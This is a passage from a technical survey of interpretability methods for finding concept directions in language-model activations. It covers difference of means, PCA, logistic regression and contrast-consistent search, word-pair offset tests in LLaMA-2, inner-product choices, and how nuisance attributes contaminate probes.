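
mean of (p · dᵢ)² = (p · δ)² + variance of p · dᵢ

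where the variance on the right is that of the differences before the signs were reversed. The component follows δ if the gap between the classes is large compared with the variation between pairs. Otherwise it may follow something else. With the normalised toy offsets, each used once in either direction, the correct pairs give (0.23, 0, 0.97), which separates capitals from countries. The shuffled pairs give (−0.66, 0.75, 0.02), which separates China and Beijing from France and Paris.

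By default, *Representation Engineering* pairs texts at random and uses labels only to choose the sign of the first principal component of the differences. In every direction, the difference between two independently chosen activations has twice the variance of a single activation, so this component is roughly the direction in which the activations vary most. According to the paper, the results are often satisfactory, but a small fraction of runs did much worse because the first component had captured a superficial feature of the sample.

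Logistic regression doesn't use pairs at all. It estimates the probability that a text is positive as

P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is w, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* computes one from 50 positive and 50 negative texts. In general, w isn't parallel to δ because the classifier gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class. Suppose δ is (1, 1), and the coordinates are independent and normally distributed within each class, with variances of 1 and 25. The best w is then proportional to (1, 0.04), with an AUROC of 0.76, while δ has an AUROC of only 0.61. A difference of means can therefore classify worse than the best linear classifier even when it is estimated perfectly.

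Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looks for truth without using labels for what is true. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering yes (x⁺) and one answering no (x⁻). As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, CCS first normalises the activations to remove the difference in wording. It does so by subtracting the average yes activation from the yes texts and the average no activation from the no texts, which eliminates the difference of means between them. It then trains a classifier p(x) of the same form as above to minimise the average over pairs of

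[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the classifier from giving 0.5 to everything.

This loss depends on how the texts are paired. If the right answer is yes for one question and no for another, a good classifier might give the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with an average loss of 0.01. Swapping the two no texts gives (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) and raises the average loss to 1.05. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still uses the method.

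The original paper reported an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS and 67.2% for the models' ordinary answers, according to *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the loss equally well. For example, a classifier could give 1 to the yes text and 0 to the no text whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero although it ignores whether the answers are true. (Whether a linear classifier can do this depends on the activations.)

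| Method | Direction | Can shuffling the pairs change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | positive average minus negative average | no |
| Contrastive activation addition | average of the dᵢ | no |
| SAND | sum of the dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖ | yes |
| First principal component | p that maximises Σᵢ (p · dᵢ)² | yes |
| Logistic regression | w that best predicts the labels | no |
| Contrast-consistent search | w that minimises the paired loss | yes |

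A method that depends on the pairing doesn't thereby test whether the pairs share an offset. The animal classifier depends on the pairing too.

### When class separation is enough

For many concepts, researchers claim only that a direction separates two classes. A direction for positive sentiment, for example, should separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and the reviews don't need to be paired. In such cases, it isn't a problem that shuffling the pairs leaves the direction unchanged. The researcher still has to rule out other differences between the classes, which shuffling the pairs wouldn't reveal.

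A relation such as *capital-of* also depends on which capital belongs to which country, and δ does not capture this pairing. In the toy vocabulary, *France* + δ is (4.5, 0, 3), which is close to *Paris* at (4, 0, 3). If we swap the vectors of *Paris* and *Beijing*, δ and the sum stay the same, but the nearby word is now *Beijing*. Claims about activations can depend on pairing too, for example the claim that adding a truth direction moves a false statement to its own corrected version. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether the sum is closer to that correction than to the corrections of other statements, and how much of this closeness existed before adding δ.

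Difference directions avoid one problem of the analogy test. Scoring by projection doesn't search for the nearest word, so it can't return a question word as the answer and needs no exclusion rule. The score also doesn't depend on which other words lie near the sum. But the result varies with the choice of negative texts, because a concept is easier to separate from random text than from closely related text.

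Within-pair similarity also matters less when each text gets its own score. It can matter again if the researcher measures accuracy by checking which text in a matched pair scores higher, as *Representation Engineering* does for probability and risk (92.6% and 90.7% correct). Suppose the average scores of the two classes differ by 1, and scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A positive text then scores higher than an unrelated negative text 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.76). With the same direction, if the scores of matched texts correlate at 0.75, the positive text scores higher than its match 92% of the time, because most of the variation is common to both texts and cancels.

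### How averaging flatters a direction

Researchers sometimes support a direction by showing that individual offsets agree with their average. As with word pairs, the agreement looks better than it is because every offset is part of the average. Fournier and colleagues derive the size of this effect as follows. Let o₁, …, o_N be offsets of length 1, ō their average, and C their concentration. The cosine between oᵢ and ō is oᵢ · ō / ‖ō‖. Averaging it over all the offsets gives ō · ō / ‖ō‖, which is ‖ō‖, the length of the average. To find that length, we multiply out the square:

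‖ō‖² = (1/N²) [Σᵢ oᵢ · oᵢ + Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} oᵢ · oⱼ] = (1/N²) [N + N(N − 1)C]

mean similarity = √(1/N + (N − 1)C/N)

A new offset from the same source is not included in the average, so its expected similarity is C divided by ‖ō‖, which is 0 when C is 0.

| Offsets averaged | Concentration | Similarity to own average | Expected similarity of a held-out offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
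| 50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The bias is small in the last row, which uses the concentration of inflectional relations in word2vec. Even there, the held-out similarity (0.53) is much higher than the concentration (0.295), because an average is less noisy than a single offset. The two numbers measure different things, so neither is a useful benchmark for the other.

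The effect on classification can be much worse. Suppose a researcher divides 100 texts into two classes at random and computes a difference of means from their activations. Each text pulls the average of its own class towards itself, so it tends to score on the correct side. If the activations vary independently and equally in D dimensions, and each class has n texts, the AUROC on those same texts is about Φ(√(D/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50 texts per class and 4,096 dimensions, this is practically 1, although the AUROC on new texts would be 0.5. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, but even with 100 dimensions the AUROC on the same texts is 0.92, so decodability can only be shown on held-out texts.

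A direction can have a high AUROC on held-out texts without being well determined. Scherbakov and colleagues computed pairs of vectors from separate samples of their stories and measured how well the vectors in each pair agreed.

| Stories per class | Median AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between independent vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

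The derivation for clusters explains these cosines. If s² is the variance of the difference between single stories, averaging n differences reduces the variance to s²/n, so two independent estimates should have a cosine of about ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + s²/n). The values for 8 stories imply that s² is 9 to 12.5 times ‖δ‖². The formula then predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches the measurements. For single stories it predicts only 0.07 to 0.10, so the difference between one story and its opposite is nearly at right angles to the next such difference. Individual offsets can evidently agree very weakly even when the classes separate almost perfectly.

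### The case for the difference of means

The method takes little compute and leaves the researcher little to tune. Panickssery and colleagues computed a direction in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the main alternatives and chooses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from four of their five languages and tested them on stories in the fifth. The directions separated those stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.997, so they don't just capture the vocabulary of a single language.

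There is also a theoretical argument, which Belrose makes in a blog post for EleutherAI, a research group. Suppose a network reads some concept from its activations h with a linear predictor, β · h + α, where β is unknown to us. We want a vector of fixed length that is certain to raise the predictor's output when added to h. Belrose assumes only that the predictor predicts our labels better than a constant would, as measured by a loss that is convex and falls as the output moves in the correct direction. The usual losses for classifiers meet both conditions.

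We first show that β · δ must be positive. If it weren't, the predictor's average output for positive texts would be no higher than for negative ones. Replacing every output with its class average wouldn't increase the loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average wouldn't increase it either, because this would raise the output for positive texts and lower it for negative ones, or leave both unchanged. A constant would then do at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor beats every constant.

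Adding δ therefore moves every such predictor's output the right way, and no other direction guarantees this. Suppose δ is (1, 0) and the edit is along (0.8, 0.6). A predictor with β proportional to (1, −3) has a positive dot product with δ, and with a suitable scale and intercept it can outperform a constant predictor. But its dot product with the edit, before scaling, is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the edit lowers its output. Any direction that isn't parallel to δ has a component at right angles to it, and some possible predictor has a large enough negative weight on that component to reverse the effect. Belrose concludes that δ is the best choice in the worst case.

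A second EleutherAI post gives a similar result for erasing a concept. When the classes are the same size, subtracting δ/2 from every positive activation and adding δ/2 to every negative one gives both classes the same average. No linear classifier can then do better than a constant prediction, and no change with a smaller average squared distance achieves this. But the edit requires the label of every text, and according to the post, it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear network to extract. *MidSteer* later proved that ordinary steering to erase a concept is a special case of a more general optimal method.

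The theorem about adding δ applies to the true class averages, and an estimate from eight stories can be far from them. It covers only linear predictors, but the later layers of a language model are not linear. It also guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, because the output of a predictor that barely beats a constant may hardly change. If β is known, a step along β has a larger effect than a step of the same length along δ.

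Belrose allows for mislabelled texts and for a network that uses a concept different from ours but correlated with it. This makes the theorem useful for steering, but δ can then be optimal without being the direction of the concept the researcher named it after. If the true statements in a contrast set are longer than the false ones, so that a linear predictor of length predicts the truth labels better than a constant does, adding δ is guaranteed to raise the predicted length too.

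## Word-pair tests on the vocabulary vectors and hidden states of language models

A language model's unembedding vectors are its counterpart to a list of word embeddings. The dot product of the final activation with the offset between two unembedding vectors gives the model's log odds of one word over the other. If the offsets of many word pairs point in the same direction, projecting the activation onto that direction predicts the log odds for all of them, up to scale.

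### Concept directions in LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, build a definition on this property. They call two words a counterfactual pair if the words differ in one concept and nothing else, as *king* and *queen* differ only in sex. A concept has a direction g if the offset of every such pair is a positive multiple of g. The offsets may differ in length, but not in direction. It follows that

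log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = α (emb(x) · g)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same g has to work for *man* and *woman* and for the French *roi* and *reine*.

They tested the definition on the unembedding vectors of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and its vectors have 4,096 dimensions. According to the main text, 22 of the 27 concepts come from BATS, but according to the appendix, only 18 do. ChatGPT wrote the word lists for eight others, and the last came from a published list of capitals. Both words of a pair have to be single tokens, which excludes *princess* because LLaMA-2 splits it in two. This rule left 63 pairs of singular and plural nouns, but only 15 pairs of countries and capitals and five pairs of adjectives with and without *un-*. Some of the remaining tokens are ambiguous. For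 example, the token for the French word *est* (east) is also a piece of *estuary*.

For each concept, Park and colleagues averaged the offsets to estimate g. They then projected each offset onto the direction computed from all the other pairs, since including the offset in the average would bias the comparison. As a baseline, they projected the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. In their histograms, the counterfactual offsets have clearly larger projections than the random ones for every concept except thing–part (*bus*–*seats*).

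### What the random pairs rule out

The paper describes the baseline only as "randomly sampled word pairs". If both words in a pair are drawn independently from the same vocabulary, their offset is equally likely to point either way, so its projection onto any direction averages zero. Country-capital pairs will then score above the baseline merely because capitals as a group lie apart from countries. Shuffling the capitals among the countries would give a fairer comparison because it keeps this gap.

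But even with shuffled pairs, the average projection can't detect the matching, because it depends only on the average offset, which shuffling leaves unchanged. The vectors for France, China and their capitals in the first section illustrate this:

| Pairs | Projections onto the average direction | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| correct | 1.94 and 2.18 | 2.06 |
| shuffled | 1.21 and 2.91 | 2.06 |

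Leaving each pair out of its own average makes the equality approximate, but the error is small unless there are very few pairs. We need the spread of the projections or the cosines between individual offsets to find out whether the vectors match *France* with *Paris*. Fournier and colleagues computed pairing consistency, which uses those cosines, for the input token vectors of BERT and GPT-2.

For a concept such as French versus Spanish, a researcher may only need the two classes to be separate. The definition is stricter and requires every offset to be parallel to g. In the previous section, the stories about opposite concepts separated almost perfectly, although their individual offsets were nearly at right angles to one another.

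Park and colleagues also projected the final activations for passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia onto the French–Spanish direction, and the two languages separated. They didn't separate along the male–female direction, which is useful evidence that the result depends on the direction chosen. But separation along the French–Spanish direction was close to inevitable, because the projection is proportional to the average log odds of the Spanish word over the French one across 35 pairs. Any model that gives Spanish words higher odds in Spanish text than in French text will pass this test, whether or not the offsets are parallel.

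They also added a male–female vector to the final activation for "Long live the". The most probable next word changed from *king* to *queen*, and at the largest strength *lady*, *woman* and *women* were also among the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", *woman* came first and *queen* second. Apparently the vector makes feminine words in general more probable, and the context favors the royal one, as closeness to *king* did in the analogy test.

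### Why cosine depends on the inner product

Training a language model doesn't determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every final activation. Their dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But two offsets between unembedding vectors that were (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. The same offsets can therefore be closer to parallel in one model than in another with identical outputs.

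Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which claims remain true after a change of coordinates. Any invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so the claim that all offsets point in exactly the same direction doesn't depend on the choice of inner product. Real offsets are only roughly parallel, though, and a suitable map can change a cosine of 0.3 to almost any other value. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all cosines, and uniform scaling still changes lengths.

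Rescaling the activations changes a classifier's weights differently from offsets. When the first coordinate of the activations doubles, the first coordinate of an offset also doubles, but the first weight has to halve to keep the score the same. An offset of (1, 1) and a weight vector of (1, 1) have a cosine of 1 before the change and 0.8 after it. Researchers who use cosine to compare a difference of means with classifier weights therefore assume a particular geometry for the activation space.

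Yao and colleagues object to cosines in some parts of a model but not others. Inside an attention layer, the model compares "query" and "key" vectors to decide which tokens to draw on. Transforming the queries and undoing the effect in the keys leaves the model's output unchanged, so cosines between keys are a property of one particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes. This problem doesn't affect the main activations between layers, where researchers usually look for concept directions. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, even if other weights would give different angles, but they want anyone who generalises from them to show that they recur across training runs.

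Park and colleagues instead choose an inner product by its effect on concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, as sex and language do in *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are always at right angles. To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This still leaves one free scaling factor per dimension. They admit that they have no principle for choosing these factors and take the simplest option:

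⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov⁻¹ y

where Cov is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors. The formula amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then taking an ordinary dot product. In the example above, the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors and the result stays the same, so both models now give the same angle. The formula also links the two kinds of vector. Multiplying g by Cov⁻¹ turns a direction between words into a vector to add to an activation, and Park and colleagues made their male–female steering vector this way.

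Under this inner product, most of the 27 directions in LLaMA-2 are nearly orthogonal to one another. The exceptions are mainly directions for related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary inner product gave similar results in LLaMA-2. It did not do so in Google's Gemma-2B.

### Right angles between arbitrary concepts

Yao and colleagues cite an objection from Golechha and colleagues that vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening adds to the effect. The objection also concerns a follow-up paper on categories by Park's group, which predicts that the vector for *animal* is at right angles to the vector from *animal* to *mammal*. Golechha and colleagues found the same right angles for categories of arbitrary words, and even for an unembedding matrix of random numbers.

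A short calculation shows how much whitening does by itself. Let X be the table of k token vectors in n dimensions, after subtracting their mean. The dot products between the whitened vectors form the matrix kP, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. This P is a projection matrix, so P² = P, and its diagonal entries add up to n. The squares in row i therefore add up to the diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ. If the whitened vectors are about equally long, every diagonal entry is about n/k, and the cosines between one token and all the others satisfy

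mean of cos² ≈ 1/n − 1/k

For LLaMA-2 this gives a typical cosine of 0.015. The formula no longer contains the original vectors, so an untrained model would give the same result. If there were as many dimensions as tokens, the typical cosine would be practically zero, and any invented system of categories would show the predicted right angles. A near-zero inner product between two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to represent them separately.

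The exceptions to orthogonality are also hard to interpret, because related concepts tend to share words. Even if all token vectors were orthogonal and equally long, *accepts* − *accept* and *accepted* − *accept* would have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract *accept*. The averages of these differences over any list of verbs would have the same cosine. The English–French and French–German directions would have a cosine of −0.5 if they used the same French words, while English–French and German–Spanish would be orthogonal. Park and colleagues report large values for the first combination and values near zero for the second, and point to French as the shared element. Computing the directions from lists without common words would show whether the large values come from shared words or from related concepts.

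Park's group met a similar problem when it answered criticism of the follow-up paper. It added a baseline that randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that *dog* might get the vector of *sandwich*. The right angles remained, because every word in the *mammal* list was also in the *animal* list. When the group computed the two vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the reassigned vectors and remained for the real ones, which is good evidence that the real vectors reflect the categories. But this baseline breaks up the classes, so it doesn't test whether matched pairs share an offset.

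### Theoretical reasons for parallel offsets

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why next-token prediction should make offsets parallel. In their model of language, every token corresponds to one combination of binary concepts, such as royal or not royal and male or female. A context determines some of these concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male or female.

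Their first theorem covers contexts that leave the concept open. If the concepts are independent and the model has learned the correct probabilities, the log odds of *queen* over *king* equal those of *woman* over *man* in every such context. Log odds are dot products between an activation and an offset, so the two offsets have the same dot product with each of these activations. They can therefore differ only outside the subspace that the activations span. But if male and female are equally probable in these contexts, the log odds are zero and the offsets have no component in that subspace, so the theorem yields no common direction.

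The second theorem covers contexts that determine the concept. After a text that rules out a man, *king* should have a probability of zero, which no finite vectors can achieve. Gradient descent (the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps) therefore keeps lengthening the offset in the direction that best separates the activations for male contexts from those for female ones. This direction is the same for every pair, so the cosine between any two offsets of the concept approaches 1 as training continues. The proof holds the activations fixed and uses a simplified loss with only two contexts, whereas real training changes activations and unembedding vectors together.

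Like the attribute model of word embeddings, this model suits sex or number better than it suits capitals. Jiang and colleagues report that simulations and tests on LLaMA-2 support their theory. They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, which may be why that inner product worked so well in LLaMA-2. The result for Gemma-2B shows that gradient descent doesn't always do this.

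### Held-out words and permuted labels

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) start from similar assumptions and derive that final activations are approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the underlying concepts. It follows that the average difference for a concept should align with the weights of a linear classifier for the same concept, but not with the weights for other concepts. They tested this on Park's 27 concepts with models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families. Using activations doesn't require single-token words, so they could include 158 countries and capitals instead of 15. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the 27 × 27 table of dot products was close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 on the diagonal and lower values elsewhere.

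In the main experiment, the same words produced both the differences and the classifiers, which could inflate the agreement. The researchers repeated the experiment with half of the data for the differences and the other half for the classifiers, using several random splits. They also trained classifiers on randomly permuted labels as a null baseline. They conclude from the heat maps that the agreement doesn't come from reusing the words.

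Permuting the labels is a sound check against overfitting, but it mixes the two classes and so removes the gap between them along with everything else. Shuffling the pairs would not have helped, since neither the average difference nor the classifier depends on which words are paired. The experiment supports the claim that the classes are separated in the same direction for new words, but it provides no evidence about whether matched pairs share an offset.

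The dot product of a difference vector and a weight vector is the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates affects the two in opposite ways that cancel. Scaling both vectors to length 1 turns the dot product into a cosine, which depends on the coordinates.

### Offsets between hidden states

With activations, unlike lists of word vectors, an experimenter can also add an offset while a model processes a new text and check whether the model gives the right answer for that text. Since 2023, several lines of work have looked for relations inside the network in related ways. Jack Merullo and colleagues wrote about word2vec-style vector arithmetic in language models. "Function vectors" are activations that experimenters estimate from many examples and use to change a model's behaviour on new inputs.

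Evan Hernandez and colleagues studied linear relation decoding, which replaces the constant offset with a more flexible formula, b* ≈ Wb + c, where W is a matrix. A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves b unchanged. If we fitted this formula to many shuffled pairs, there would be no relation between countries and capitals for the fit to capture, so the prediction for every country would be close to the average capital. With correct pairs, the fit can use the differences between *France* and *China* to predict different capitals. We could therefore test the matching directly by leaving some countries out of the fitting and counting how often their predictions lie closest to the right capital.

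Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, applies a test of this kind to facts that a model has just read. Given a text such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear.", Zhou asks the model what Alice eats, then what Bob eats, and subtracts the activations at the last token of the prompt. The two prompts differ only in the name in the question, so the subtraction cancels most of what is specific to a list. Zhou averages the differences over many lists with different names and calls the result the ordinal vector. For new names, the mean cosine between the difference and this vector was 0.93 in a Qwen model, 0.88 in a Gemma model and 0.92 in a Llama model. The comparable figure for inflectional relations in word2vec was about 0.53.

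Zhou reversed the order of the facts to test whether the vector represented a change of person or a change of position in the list. The same change of question then produced a vector pointing almost the opposite way, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85, so the direction depends on the order of the facts and not on the people. In another variant, Alice and Bob share the first fact, and Carol, the third name, has the second. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation was closer to the average for second facts than to the average for the name's position.

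Zhou then used lists of four facts. Adding the vector for "first to second" to a question about the first fact should make the model answer with the content of the second. The first three rows of the table come from one set of words, and the rest come from another set, for which Zhou scaled all the vectors to the same length.

| Vector added | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinal vector from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
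| random direction of equal length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| change taken from the same list | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| ordinal vector, scaled | 71.3% | 41.7% | 10.3% |
| vector from the questions without the facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| vector from the names in order, without the facts | 2.5% | 1.3% | 3.9% |

The random directions are a weak control, like random word pairs, because almost any of them will fail to produce one particular answer. Zhou's choice of four facts is more informative because all four answers are foods, so a vector that merely led towards food words would not pick out the right one. The vectors computed without the facts rule out the possibility that the wording of the question or the order of the names is enough to produce the right answer.

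However, the vector seems to encode the step from one list position to another, not the relation between a person and a food. Zhou computed a vector from lists about eating, rescaled it and applied it to other relations. Across six relations, it did almost as well as a vector made for each relation, within five percentage points. The lists share the step between positions, but each supplies its own content. The average activations for each position accounted for only part of the variation between questions: 66% in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma.

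## When the contrasted texts differ in more than the concept

Zhou wrote the lists of facts and could reverse their order to test whether a vector followed the person or the position. Most researchers have less control over their contrast sets. In restaurant reviews, for example, people who praise the service tend to praise the food as well. If we subtract the average activation on reviews that criticise the service from the average on reviews that praise it, some of the difference will come from what the reviews say about the food.

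### How a correlated attribute enters the direction

Let T be the target concept (whether the service was good) and N a nuisance attribute (whether the food was good), each with the value 1 or 0. Suppose that good service shifts an activation by the vector t, and good food shifts it by n:

h = c + T t + N n + other variation

Half of the reviews have T = 1, and N agrees with T in a share ρ of each class. The food is then good in a share ρ of the reviews with good service and in a share 1 − ρ of those with bad service. If the other variation averages out, the two class averages are c + t + ρn and c + (1 − ρ)n. The difference of means is

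δ = t + (2ρ − 1)n

At ρ = 0.5 the food drops out. At ρ = 0.9 the direction is t + 0.8n.

A high AUROC doesn't rule this out. If t and n are orthogonal unit vectors, the score h · δ is T + 0.8N, ignoring a constant and the other variation. Every review with good service then scores at least 1 and every review with bad service scores at most 0.8, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for a score that follows T alone. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes this argument for T + αN with any α between 0 and 1.

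Noise makes the two scores differ, though not always in the way a researcher would hope. In the table, the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| Test reviews in which food and service agree | AUROC of t | AUROC of t + 0.8n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| none | 0.92 | 0.59 |

The contaminated direction does better on held-out reviews from the same source, because food sentiment is a good predictor of service sentiment in those reviews. A researcher who picks the direction with the highest held-out AUROC would therefore pick the contaminated one.

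### Edits that change only the nuisance attribute

Klein measured how much real scores depend on a nuisance attribute by editing texts so that only this attribute changed and recording how far the score moved. The experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four combinations of target and nuisance. For each combination, Klein computed 70 scores, called "extractors", using different methods, settings and layers. The methods were the difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares (which builds a few directions from the way the activations vary with the label). Klein chose the training texts so that ρ was 0.9.

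The last two columns of the table cover only the extractors whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one, within a margin of 0.01. They show how far the score shifts on average when the nuisance changes, as a share of the gap between the two target classes. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance attribute | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
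| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| restaurant reviews | service sentiment | food sentiment | .54 to .83 | .25 to .63 |
| biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | .09 to .42 | .11 to .33 |
| product reviews | negative sentiment | negation | .03 to .12 | .02 to .11 |
| product reviews | negative sentiment | first person | .11 to .22 | .06 to .25 |

The best AUROC was between .966 and .998 in every row. In the restaurant reviews, rewriting what the reviewer said about the food could move a "service" score most of the way to the other class. For biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen extractors were equivalent to the best, so AUROC was almost no help in choosing between a score that shifted by .09 and one that shifted by .42.

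People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset. A language model made the other edits by swapping names and pronouns or replacing phrases, such as "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models, one of which had also made those edits, then judged whether the target had stayed the same, and Klein used only the pairs that both accepted. They accepted 93% of the edits to biographies but only 41% of those to restaurant reviews. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved the scores by .01 to .06. Editing alone therefore doesn't explain the larger shifts, although the placebo edits to restaurant reviews were smaller than the real ones.

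The extractors also passed a convergent test. When people rewrote the service instead of the food, the scores from every extractor with an AUROC close to the best moved by .84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as a measure of service sentiment should. Campbell and Fiske's distinction applies here because the scores respond to the right property and also to a wrong one. We can't use AUROC to predict which scores are more sensitive to the nuisance, since its rank correlation with that sensitivity ranged from −.61 to +.38, depending on the setting.

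The product reviews had two nuisances, negation and first-person words, to test where the dependence comes from. Negation naturally appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. With ρ set to 0.9 for each, the typical shift was .12 to .17 for the first person and .05 to .06 for negation. A nuisance can therefore enter a direction even if it has no natural connection with the concept, if the two happen to agree in the training texts.

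### Balanced training and overlapping directions

When Klein trained on texts with ρ = 0.5, the average shift shrank to within .08 of zero for biographies and product reviews. For restaurant reviews, it fell to between .02 and .28 with Qwen. Many individual reviews still moved in one direction or the other, by a median of .25.

The formula suggests why balance may not be enough. It removes n from δ, but the score can still depend on N. An edit that changes only N moves the score by δ · n, while the gap between the target classes is δ · t. Their ratio is

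(δ · n) / (δ · t) = [t · n + (2ρ − 1)‖n‖²] / [‖t‖² + (2ρ − 1) t · n]

At ρ = 0.5 this reduces to t · n / ‖t‖², which is zero only if t and n are at right angles. Suppose t is (1, 0) and n is (0.8, 0.6). The balanced difference of means is exactly t, but good food still moves the score by 0.8 of the gap between good and bad service. The weights (0.6, −0.8) are at right angles to n, so they would give a score that food doesn't affect and that still separates good service from bad. So the vector by which a concept shifts activations is not always the best one for measuring it.

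Overlap between concept directions matters especially for the difference of means, which doesn't correct for it. In the restaurant reviews, Klein found cosines of .65 to .83 between the service direction and the food direction. Klein used this geometry to predict how sensitive a difference of means trained on balanced data would be to food, with an average error of .11. Logistic regression picked up much less of the overlap. In artificial data without overlap, the shift at ρ = 0.9 was about .75 for all the standard methods, close to the 0.8 that the formula gives.

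### Erasure, conflicting cases and minimal pairs

A researcher who knows the nuisance can also remove it after training. For a difference of means, this would mean subtracting from δ its component along n:

δ′ = δ − (δ · n / ‖n‖²) n

The new direction is perpendicular to n, so moving the activation exactly along n doesn't change the score. Klein's version estimates n within each target class, for example from reviews with good service and either good or bad food. It then projects out these differences and trains a logistic regression on what remains.

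Another remedy is to choose the existing extractor with the highest AUROC on only the conflicting cases, where T and N disagree. In the table above, this would favour t (0.92) over t + 0.8n (0.59). Klein compared the choices on development data and then measured the shift on test edits. Each cell gives the result for Qwen, then Gemma.

| Texts and nuisance | Highest ordinary AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflicting cases | The same, with erased probes included |
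| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| restaurant reviews, food | .69 / .41 | .54 / .26 | .34 / .11 |
| biographies, gender | .22 / .24 | .13 / .14 | .03 / .02 |
| product reviews, negation | .04 / .04 | .04 / .03 | .00 / .00 |
| product reviews, first person | .17 / .10 | .11 / .08 | .07 / .04 |

These improvements lowered ordinary AUROC only slightly, by at most .012 on average. But a score equal to −N would get every conflicting case right without measuring T, so this criterion makes sense only for extractors that also do well on ordinary cases.

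Erasure didn't reduce the shift in the restaurant reviews to zero. One likely reason is that n is hard to estimate when few texts conflict. A balanced sample of 2,000 reviews with ρ = 0.9 contains only 100 conflicting reviews in each class. With ρ = 1 there are none, so no method could separate the two attributes. The effect of good food may also vary between reviews, so removing a single vector per class may not remove all of it. If t and n overlap, erasure also removes part of the target. When their cosine is 0.8, only 0.6 of the length of t remains.

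All of this requires labels for the nuisance attribute, so the researcher has to think of it first. With several nuisances, the difference of means becomes

δ = t + (2ρ₁ − 1)n₁ + (2ρ₂ − 1)n₂ + …

Balancing or erasing the food sentiment removes only that term. If satisfied diners also write longer reviews, the length term remains unless length varies only with the food sentiment. Similarly, a low AUROC on conflicting cases reveals only the nuisance that defines the conflict. Klein therefore treats these checks as necessary evidence of construct validity but doesn't claim that passing them establishes it.

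Minimal pairs, which differ only in the passage that expresses the concept, come closest to controlling for unwanted differences that nobody has identified, because whatever the two texts share cancels out. But the edit can change more than the researcher intended. Two additional language models classified 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as having altered the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as having broken the text. Even a perfect edit can't separate attributes that necessarily change together. Replacing *France* with *Japan* in "The city of Paris is in France" makes the sentence false and also pairs two names that seldom occur together.

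### Truth and association

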